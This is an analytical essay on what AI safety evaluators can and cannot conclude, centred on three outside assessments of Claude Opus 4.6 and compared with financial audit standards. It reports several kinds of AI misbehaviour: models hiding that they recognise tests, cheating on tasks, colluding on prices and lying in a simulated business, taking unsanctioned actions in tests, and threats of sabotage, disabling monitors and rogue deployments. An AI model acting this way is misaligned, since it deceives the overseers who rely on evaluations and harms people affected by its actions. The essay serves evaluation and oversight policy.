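All of this applies to "safe" too, for every kind of harm the word covers. Without agreed criteria, a test result alone does not lead to a verdict. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes, for example, that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the company's "high" risk threshold. OpenAI did not explain why, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

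Testing can also miss what a model is able to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task may succeed when someone uses better prompts, tools or training methods. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

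Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks where METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its own AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. These are older models, but an evaluator who fails to get a dangerous result from any model still has to show that nobody else could.

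In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart set out what an evaluator must assume to get from "the model failed our tests" to "the model lacks dangerous capabilities":

- The evaluator has thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
- The evaluator has drawn out everything the model can do.

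They think evaluators could in principle justify these assumptions for misuse by people. The evaluator only has to outdo the likely attackers, and a developer can help by providing a version of the model without safety training, which attackers cannot get. But this advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model. For a model acting on its own, the evaluator would have to find everything the model could find, including methods no human has thought of. Baited tests can reveal bad behaviour, but they do not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well may only have noticed the bait.

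Predicting what the next model will be able to do requires further assumptions. Developers' safety plans often assume that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does, early enough to act on. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the signs and the ability could appear at the same time. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend all these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

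Their claim about upper limits goes a little too far, because a failed attempt by a capable tester is evidence. Suppose a testing team gets harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it gets none from a new model, Kaur's method cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. But the team has to measure its success rate on models already known to have the dangerous ability. If the new model hides its abilities better than those models, the result is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

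A model, or the way people use it, can also change after the test. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The safeguards in a test can also differ from those in the public version. AISI tests for dangerous hacking abilities with the internet available and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test in July 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was an important finding about those models under those conditions, but it does not show how often the public version, with its filters on, would do the same.

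Even an evaluator that solved all these problems and knew the exact risk would still face the acceptability decision.

### Whether better evidence could support the claim

Developers can also look inside the model, monitor it in use, and combine all the evidence into a structured argument. Each of these supports stronger claims than testing alone, but none of them supports the claim that a model will never deceive.

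Looking inside the model could help with evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six openly available models, and in all six the detectors separated test prompts from prompts typical of real use better than chance. An evaluator might use such a detector to estimate r. However, a model can represent the difference without acting on it, and a detector that works on known cases may miss new ones. An evaluator could properly report that "a detector that caught 95 percent of the deceptions we planted found none in 10,000 conversations", but could not conclude that those conversations contained no deception.

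Monitoring provides far more data than testing, and the data come from real use. Suppose a monitor checks all 100 million uses in a day, catches 90 percent of deceptions and finds none. The upper limit on the deception rate falls to about three in 100 million, roughly 10,000 times lower than the limit from 10,000 tests. This is the best evidence of a low rate that an evaluator is likely to get, but it arrives after release, too late to prevent a catastrophe. It also describes past use and depends on the monitor catching 90 percent of deceptions. Williams and colleagues warn that detecting strategic deception often relies on models reasoning in text that people can read, which future models may not do.

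Testers also have better ways to decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next use will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers can check the limit after every trial and stop as soon as it is low enough, and the limit remains statistically valid. In an experiment with records of real coding sessions, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10 percent. Such a result could be useful to a developer, but it falls far short of showing that a model is safe.

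A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators adopted the idea in the 1960s, and several AI developers now include safety cases in their policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests at the time of release. Engineers can argue that an aircraft engine is safe because they reduced its hazards at every stage of design, and passing tests is only one part of that argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover choices made in training, safeguards at release and monitoring until the model is retired.

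A safety case can support a claim that no single test could. Suppose tests show that a model tries to switch off its monitoring in at most 0.1 percent of opportunities, and that a second safeguard catches 95 percent of attempts. Then the model succeeds in at most 0.005 percent of opportunities, as long as it is no more likely to try when the second safeguard is weak. An evaluator can check the evidence for each figure and identify that assumption as the weak point. It can then sign a conclusion about one danger, for one version of the model with its current safeguards.

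Even with a safety case, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues explain that this is normally the "risk owner", the person or organisation responsible for the system. British regulation requires the owner to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues also note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite, which makes it very hard to compare cost with benefit.

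### What is impossible in principle and what is impossible now

Some of these limits will remain however good testing becomes. A finite number of samples without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is zero, and evaluators have to rely on samples because even a short message can take more forms than anyone could ever test. Li and colleagues point out that if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm, sampling also cannot put an upper limit on the expected damage from unseen failures. No measurement can determine how much risk people ought to accept.

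A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input without sampling. Feakins and colleagues expect such proofs to be difficult for large general-purpose models. Someone would also first have to define "deceive" precisely enough to prove anything about it. Proofs about the software around a model are more realistic. For example, an engineer might prove that an agent cannot send data out of a sealed test environment, whatever the model outputs.

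The other obstacles come from the current state of the science. Evaluators cannot yet measure r well, tell when they have found everything a model can do, or agree on what counts as deception. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone could verify the motives of models that act on their own, even in principle. But they attribute most of the limits they describe to the current approach, in which evaluators judge a model by its behaviour. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings could change that.

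An evaluator's list of declined judgments should distinguish permanent refusals from those it will review. The evaluator can permanently refuse to infer "this model will never deceive" from clean test results. If it also refuses to state the most that a model could do, it should give that refusal a review date.

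## Three evaluators report on Claude Opus 4.6

Three outside evaluators examined Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 around the time of its release in February 2026. Apollo Research declined to assess it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its findings and added a paragraph of limitations. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour was very low. All three were concerned that the model could recognise tests, but they differed on how much an evaluator could still say.

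### Apollo's withheld assessment

Anthropic gave Apollo two early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training, one on 24 January and the other on 26 January. Apollo's preliminary tests found no "egregious misalignment", meaning no blatant pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. But the model showed high levels of verbalised evaluation awareness, meaning that it often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment "at this stage" and stated that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo co-wrote and endorsed this summary, which Anthropic published in its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release.

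The summary gives the dates of access, the result and the reason for declining, but not the number of tests, how often the model's output mentioned being tested, or how long the missing experiments would have taken. A regulator who wanted the assessment finished would have to ask Apollo for those details.

Apollo's tests must have provided some evidence, because a clumsy schemer would probably have given itself away even if it suspected a test. Suppose a third of seriously misaligned models would give themselves away in such tests, and no well-aligned model would appear to scheme. A clean result would then cut the odds of serious misalignment in Opus 4.6 by a third. If only one misaligned model in 50 were that clumsy, the odds would fall by 2 percent. Nobody knows the right fraction, so Apollo in effect treated a small, unknown amount of evidence as zero. In a document of some 200 pages with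 mostly favourable results, that probably misled readers less than "we found nothing" would have.

### AISI's findings and their limits

AISI tested an early version of the model over three working days and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version. It looked only for sabotage of AI safety research by a model working inside an AI company.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI ran such tests on four earlier models. A second AI model plays the user and makes up the computer's responses, while the model under test works as a research assistant. For example, the assistant might have to write training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and could sabotage the work by writing bad data. AISI varies the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the assistant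 itself or another model, and whether the assistant works alone or with a user. To make the setting convincing, AISI copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6. It also compared the model with two predecessors:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
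| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

For the second measure, AISI shows the model a simulated conversation and a real one and asks which is the test. For the third, it asks the model about one conversation at a time.

Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising tests when AISI asked, but it raised the subject unprompted far less often. Anthropic found much the same in its own tests and wrote that the model is "not consistently forthright about this awareness". This makes the 2.3 percent figure less reassuring than it looks, because evaluators may not know which results to distrust when a model doesn't write down its suspicions.

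The 80 percent figure is easier to interpret than the 45.5 percent. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so 80 percent shows a real but imperfect ability. The 45.5 percent score, on single conversations, depends on how readily the model calls anything a test, and AISI's summary does not include how often the model mistook real work for a test.

If the model recognised 45.5 percent of the tests and always behaved well in those, the upper limit on its sabotage rate would be about 1.8 times higher than if it had recognised none. With 300 clean conversations, for instance, the limit would rise from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent. Readers cannot work out the actual limit because the summary does not give the number of conversations.

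The percentages also depend heavily on the set-up. In the earlier case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. In the comparison with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5's figure was 11.4 percent. AISI may have changed the scenarios or the way it counted. Its figures are useful for comparing models within one round of testing, but a regulator should not apply a fixed limit, such as "no more than 5 percent", across rounds.

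Another uncertainty is how often the AI grader in the case study would miss real sabotage. It flagged some conversations as possible sabotage, and people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on.

AISI described the larger problems in its limitations paragraph on Opus 4.6. It warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only once it was confident of not getting caught or some other trigger occurred. The model might also have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. And AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios, all concerning one route to harm.

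Apollo could have published a report like this, since it had also run some tests and found nothing egregious. AISI had scenarios ready and results for earlier models to compare with, so it had something to report even if the sabotage result was weak. For example, the fall in refusals from about 60 percent to 26 percent does not depend much on whether the model was hiding anything, and it matters to anyone who wants to use the model for safety research.

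### What METR's opinion rested on

METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing significantly to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". The report did not cover catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse the model.

METR received a draft on 11 February, after the release. It saw the five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also drew on its earlier measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and on preliminary results from other tests. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it rated the main claims separately:

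| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that it pursues consistently | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
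| The model's limited hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

METR's first major objection was that the model could probably recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by using material from real work and by suppressing internal signals that might lead the model to recognise a test. Anthropic believed it had the problem under control for now. METR wanted a proper study of how often the model recognised tests and how this changed its behaviour.

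METR had found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though its methods for the two models were not identical. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of runs. None of this showed a secret plan, but METR concluded that other misbehaviour might also have gone undetected.

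The second major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. Opus 4.6 had exceeded most of the thresholds in Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. But METR pointed out that five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They might have felt pressure to change them.

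Some of METR's reasoning depends on information that outsiders cannot check. For instance, Anthropic privately told METR that one of its own tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed, but METR also thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained uncaught errors.

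METR had doubts about the reasoning but agreed with the overall conclusion. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities.

Those weeks are good evidence about only some of the dangers. If Opus 4.6 had spectacular abilities that Anthropic's tests had missed, some of its many users would probably have noticed. But the dangers in Anthropic's report include hiding back doors in software and corrupting the training data of future models, and either could go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle hide its misalignment for many months after release, although it thought this very unlikely.

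The evidence also came too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model. A regulator who asks for an opinion before release cannot expect the same confidence, even from the same evaluator with the same access.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's questions and draft review, and METR then reviewed the new version. The second review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, but METR (2026) reached the same overall conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto METR's work before publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed. METR (2026) published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first, which assessed the original version of Anthropic's report. Outsiders can therefore see how good the argument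 was before METR helped improve it.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also argued that the company's models, up to and including Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Another reason was that METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and, more importantly, had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

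METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because its own tests since the release indicated that the model could not automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

METR thus judged separately whether the developer had made its case and whether the risk was in fact low. A regulator may need both answers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a developer has to justify its decision that a model's risks are acceptable. An inadequate justification would concern the AI Office even if the model is harmless, since the developer might use the same reasoning for a more dangerous model.

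However, either half of the answer is easy to quote alone. Anthropic could accurately report that METR agreed the risk was very low, while a critic could accurately report that METR found Anthropic's case inadequate. An evaluator could reduce this problem by putting both findings in one sentence and having the developer agree to quote the whole sentence.

### Means, motive and opportunity

"Very low" has no agreed meaning, and METR gave no figure. One reader might take the phrase to mean one chance in a thousand and another one in a million. METR was more specific in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, where it asked whether AI agents inside four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

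METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected this to change substantially within months. Although "plausibly" is as vague as "very low", the conclusion is specific about the danger and the period it covers. A reader can also see what would overturn it, such as evidence that a later model could keep copies of itself running after engineers tried to shut them down.

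METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week in advance. They had no right to approve it, but they could withhold or anonymise their private information. METR marked these omissions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and stated at the top of the report that nothing else it had left out was important to those conclusions. Such a statement helps a regulator who cannot see the missing evidence, but the regulator still has to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

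A company could also leave the exercise without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its private information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that it needed good relations with the companies and that this affected its choices. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

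Such terms make it harder to interpret what an evaluator leaves out. The public learned that Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 and why, but it would not have known if a company had left METR's exercise because it disliked where the assessment was heading.

### Whether the three answers conflict

The three answers are compatible, mainly because the evaluators answered different questions. AISI reported what the model did in certain scenarios, and METR estimated a risk using every kind of evidence it could get. Apollo was asked about alignment and thought its tests could not settle the question.

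METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, which is close to Apollo's position. METR could still give an opinion about catastrophic risk because a model can have bad aims and yet be unable to act on them. METR based that opinion on the model's limited abilities, Anthropic's safeguards and the record since release. Apollo's summary mentions only access to two checkpoints, so Apollo probably had little other evidence. If that is right, the two evaluators differ more because of their evidence and the breadth of their questions than because they disagree about how far to trust tests.

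The "high levels" of spoken awareness that Apollo reported are harder to reconcile with AISI's figure of 2.3 percent. Apollo may have used scenarios that were easier to recognise, and the two may have tested different versions of the model. AISI's method of counting could also matter. In its case study, the AI model running the test could rewind a conversation and try again when the model under test became suspicious. Souly and colleagues therefore counted the behaviour in three ways: in the final attempt, across all attempts together, and by whether it appeared in any attempt. AISI does not specify in its summary for Opus 4.6 which count produced the 2.3 percent. A regulator with both reports should ask the evaluators to exchange test scenarios before concluding that either made a mistake.

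The real disagreement was between Apollo and Anthropic, which did not think this kind of awareness was preventing it from learning about important alignment problems in Opus 4.6. Anthropic could watch the model at work inside the company, study conversations that users had agreed to share, and alter the model's internal activity to make it less suspicious. This gave Anthropic good reason to be more confident than Apollo, but METR had seen much of Anthropic's case and was still not satisfied.

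Anthropic also listed "external testing" among the sources in which it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but that phrase doesn't show how little the outside testers had been able to establish. Apollo's work, by its own account, could not support Anthropic's claim, while AISI's could support it to a modest extent. Another outside tester, Andon Labs, had the model run a simulated vending business, in which the model colluded on prices and lied to suppliers and customers. METR counted this as misaligned behaviour but was less worried by it because the model sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game.

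### What a regulator could do with each answer

Apollo's refusal is most useful to a regulator that can order more testing. Apollo lacked time and better experiments, and a regulator can give it more time and help pay for the experiments. Since August, the European Commission has been able to respond to such a refusal by demanding access to the model and appointing experts to finish the work. The British government cannot do so, because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AISI cannot require changes to a model or block one it considers unsafe.

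AISI's findings are better suited to tracking change. A regulator could ask AISI to run the same scenarios on each new model to see whether models get better at recognising them. If a future model picked out the test in 99 percent of pairs, further clean results from those scenarios would be very weak evidence, and the regulator would know to pay for new scenarios.

METR's review gives a regulator the most to act on, because it came with a list of fixes. At the time, Anthropic automatically monitored about 10 percent of its internal Claude Code use, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100 percent. METR also wanted more than one AI model to do important safety checks, in case a single model missed something or colluded with the model it was checking. A regulator could pursue these measures without deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

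METR also recommended replacing the staff survey with tests that could establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and believed such tests were still feasible for models of that generation. If METR is right, evaluators should not permanently refuse to state upper limits. They could decline when they have not tested a model's abilities thoroughly enough, and say what further testing they would need.

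### Whether the refusal affected the release

Apollo's refusal had no visible effect. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three weeks after Apollo received its first checkpoint. The system card mentions no delay or extra safeguard in response to the refusal, and states that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results". Anthropic said it was still interested in working with Apollo and others on the problem.

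Apollo had little influence over the release. Anthropic's staff tested whether the model had reached certain danger thresholds, such as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. An internal team criticised their findings, and Anthropic consulted outside experts. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, then decided which level of safeguards the model needed. The process, as described, did not require an outside evaluator to reach a conclusion about alignment, so an evaluator could not delay the release by withholding one.

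Anthropic admitted in the system card that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the thresholds. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, that the model's abilities were advancing much faster than the company's formal testing procedures, and that Anthropic had gone ahead largely on intuition. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, although an outside assessment would have been especially valuable if Mowshowitz is right.

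This does not mean Apollo should have given an opinion. It had found nothing to justify calling the model dangerous, and a favourable opinion would have made the release look better supported than it was. A refusal could delay a release if a developer's policy or the law required an outside assessment first. But the developer would then have a stronger motive to press the evaluator for an answer or look for another evaluator who would give a favourable one. The rule would therefore have to cover cases where an evaluator honestly reaches no conclusion. It could, for example, allow a fixed extension for more testing and then leave the decision to the regulator.

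### AISI's position on certification

Apollo's refusal applied to one model at one time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had come closer to a general refusal in 2024. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system, meaning to give confident assurances that it was safe. AISI described other uses for evaluations, such as checking companies' claims, helping developers strengthen their safeguards and alerting governments to new risks.

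At the time, AISI planned three tiers of testing. The lightest used automated tests that took a few days and were meant to identify possible concerns quickly, and the most thorough could take several weeks. By that scale, three working days with Opus 4.6 would have been enough for only the lightest tier, which AISI did not consider a sound basis for strong claims. The comparison with its sabotage tests is rough, because AISI had devised the tiers mainly for testing dangerous abilities and safeguards.

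AISI said it refused because the science was immature, which made the refusal provisional, but it did not say what would have to improve for it to reconsider. It does not appear to have withdrawn the statement or repeated it in the same words, but what it has said since is consistent with it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that in July 2026 AISI warned anyone reading an estimate of a new model's hacking risk to always consider how much computing power the testers had used. An evaluator with a small budget can easily underestimate what a model could do for an attacker with a large one.

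In late November AISI's directors published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. AISI could hardly certify the next generation of models as safe while holding this view.

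Developers sometimes make similar disclaimers. Anthropic audited Opus 4.6 by sending it about 100,000 queries based on some 750 starting instructions, and scored it for behaviours that included deceiving users. Anthropic cautioned that a low score for a behaviour did not strongly guarantee that the behaviour would never appear in real use, and that an audit of this size was bound to miss some very rare failures. Anthropic built the model and had far more access to it than any outsider, but it also declined to say that the model would never deceive.

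Parliament may soon put more pressure on AISI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. That would leave AISI free to report measurements without deciding what is acceptable. But the committee also found that Britain lacks independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and the power to halt a deployment. If ministers ask AISI to fill the first two gaps, it will have to tell them which safety claims it can verify and whether it still refuses to certify a model as safe.

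## How financial auditors limit their opinion

An outside auditor checks a company's accounts once a year and signs an opinion on them. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion much as regulators rely on AI evaluators. But auditors, unlike AI evaluators, have detailed rules about what they may conclude and when they must withhold a conclusion.

### What the opinion covers

In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under a named set of accounting rules. Those rules are the suitable criteria. They specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as income. "Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions. If a company earns $50 million and the auditor treats errors under $2.5 million as immaterial, accounts that overstate profit by $1 million can still get a clean opinion.

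Auditors give reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. They check samples of transactions, and a well-organised fraud can go undetected even when they do the audit properly.

A clean opinion also does not mean the company is sound. Bowlin, Pickerd and Rimkus (2025) point out in *The Merits of a Pass-Fail Audit Report* that if the accounts show a company is worth little, a clean opinion should confirm to investors that it is a bad investment. An AI evaluator could likewise agree that a developer's frank report about a dangerous model was accurate without approving of the model.

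Accountants also sell a cheaper service called limited assurance, for instance on half-year accounts or sustainability reports. They mostly question managers and compare figures, and do much less checking than in an audit. They then report that nothing came to their attention to make them believe the figures were materially wrong. The strength of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly they looked, and the same applies when an AI evaluator reports finding no sabotage.

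### How auditors choose among four results

Besides the clean or "unmodified" opinion, an auditor can issue a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. The choice follows from two judgments under the international standard, which South Africa's audit regulator publishes as IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*. The auditor decides whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and then how far the problem could spread:

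| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular items, affects a substantial part of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept this definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*.

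Suppose a company reports assets of $100 million, including $6 million of goods that nobody will buy. If it refuses to correct the figure, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for those goods. If the company instead lists $60 million of loans that the borrowers will never repay, the auditor issues an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are not fair. If a flood has destroyed most of the company's records and the auditor has no other way to check the figures, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion.

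In extremely rare cases, an auditor must decline to give an opinion even with enough evidence about each uncertainty separately, because the uncertainties could interact. AI evaluators may face this problem more often, because a model might behave worse when its safeguards are weak.

An auditor with evidence that the accounts are badly wrong must give an adverse opinion rather than disclaim one. Even in a disclaimer, the auditor must describe any other problem it knows about that would have changed its opinion. An auditor that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because that might reassure readers. Apollo came close to doing this when it declined to assess Opus 4.6 but mentioned a clean preliminary result. An evaluator following this rule could still publish its measurements, as long as it did not present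 them as partial approval.

If managers obstruct an audit, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction, take the matter to the board if they refuse, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows it, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. American public companies have to disclose a change of auditor, so investors at least learn that the auditor has left.

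The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 3105*, also restricts how auditors word their exceptions. An auditor who lacks some evidence may not write that the accounts are fair "except for" the limits on the audit. The exception must concern the possible effects on the accounts. This is a good rule for AI evaluators. An evaluator following it would write "we cannot rule out that the model hides its abilities in tasks longer than a day" rather than "we had three days with the model", so that the regulator knows what might be wrong.

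### What a disclaimer costs the company

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally does not accept accounts that come with an auditor's disclaimer of opinion. Under the SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a disclaimer "for any reason" does not meet the requirement for a clear opinion. The requirement was still in the regulation when CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules, checked the text in August 2026.

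The staff also rejects adverse opinions, and it accepts qualified ones only in rare cases, when the company has obtained a waiver before filing. Without an acceptable opinion, the annual report counts as deficient and late. The company may then lose access to a quick procedure for selling new securities and a simple one for issuing shares to employees. According to an archived SEC staff bulletin, a company that buys a troubled bank may be unable to raise money from the public for up to three years if complete audited accounts of the bank are not reasonably available.

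The SEC is more flexible about some narrower reports. Under the part of the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, accountants who check whether the firms handling payments on bundled loans followed the rules may state that they cannot express an overall opinion, if they explain why. Stock exchanges can still object to a missing opinion. Compliance Week collected disclaimers that auditors issued on companies' internal controls for 2004, including one issued because the company had not completed its own assessment. In May 2005 Nasdaq threatened to delist a company over such a disclaimer.

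Because the company bears these costs, its managers have a strong reason to give the auditor access. But the auditor also has a reason to give in. Bowlin and colleagues call the American system "must-pass". An auditor who finds a material error can persuade the company to correct it, refuse to sign and risk forcing the company off the stock exchange, or sign anyway. They cite a count of only eight public companies that received qualified opinions between 2000 and 2015. Many other companies presumably corrected their accounts, so the count does not show how often auditors gave in. Bowlin and colleagues also cite experiments and records of real audits in which auditors knew about errors but did not insist on correcting them.

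They then tested what would happen if auditors could publish a failing opinion. In their online game, one player acted as a manager and negotiated with an auditor over the reported value of an asset, and a third player decided how much to invest in it. Investors' decisions were no worse when the auditor could pass or fail the value than when the auditor could only pass it. Their decisions were worse when the auditor rated how reasonable the value was on a scale from one to ten. Auditors tended to rate cautious values as more reasonable, and investors put more money into highly rated assets even when the reported value was low. A regulator could make the same mistake if an evaluator gave a developer's risk report eight out of ten for accuracy and officials read this as a score for safety.

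AI developers face no comparable penalty when an evaluator declines to reach a conclusion. Lawmakers could create one, but the SEC's rule works only because nearly every company can obtain a clean opinion. If no evaluator can yet give a clean opinion on a model's safety, requiring one would either stop every release or push evaluators to sign opinions they could not support.

### When auditors have to consider the future

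Most of an audit concerns the past year, but accounts also normally assume that the company is a "going concern", meaning that it will stay in business for the foreseeable future. A company that will finish a half-built machine may value it at what it has cost so far, while one that is about to close may value it only as scrap. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the assumption is appropriate.

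The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised its standard on going concern after corporate failures raised questions about auditors' responsibilities (IAASB, 2025). *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2025) applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, which for most companies means their 2027 accounts.

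Under the standard, an auditor "cannot predict" the events that might close a company, and does not have to state whether it will survive. The auditor has to conclude whether there is a "material uncertainty", meaning that events or conditions may cast significant doubt on the company's ability to continue. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The auditor looks for signs of trouble, such as a large loan that is about to fall due, before considering how the managers plan to deal with them.
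2. The auditor checks the managers' own assessment, including its method, assumptions and data. If it covers less than 12 months from the approval of the accounts, the auditor asks them to extend it.
3. The auditor judges whether the managers' plans are feasible and likely to be enough. If the plans rely on money from someone else, the auditor needs evidence that this person or company is willing and able to pay.

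If there is a material uncertainty and the company discloses it properly, the auditor still gives a clean opinion on the accounts but adds a warning under its own heading. If the company fails to disclose it, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion. If the auditor finds no material uncertainty, the new standard requires a separate section stating this conclusion and that it is not a guarantee.

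American rules allow less hedging. The SEC accepts going-concern warnings, but not a disclaimer of opinion issued because the company might fail. The auditor must use the words "substantial doubt" in the warning and may not make the conclusion conditional. The company must then describe its financial difficulties and present a workable plan to overcome them.

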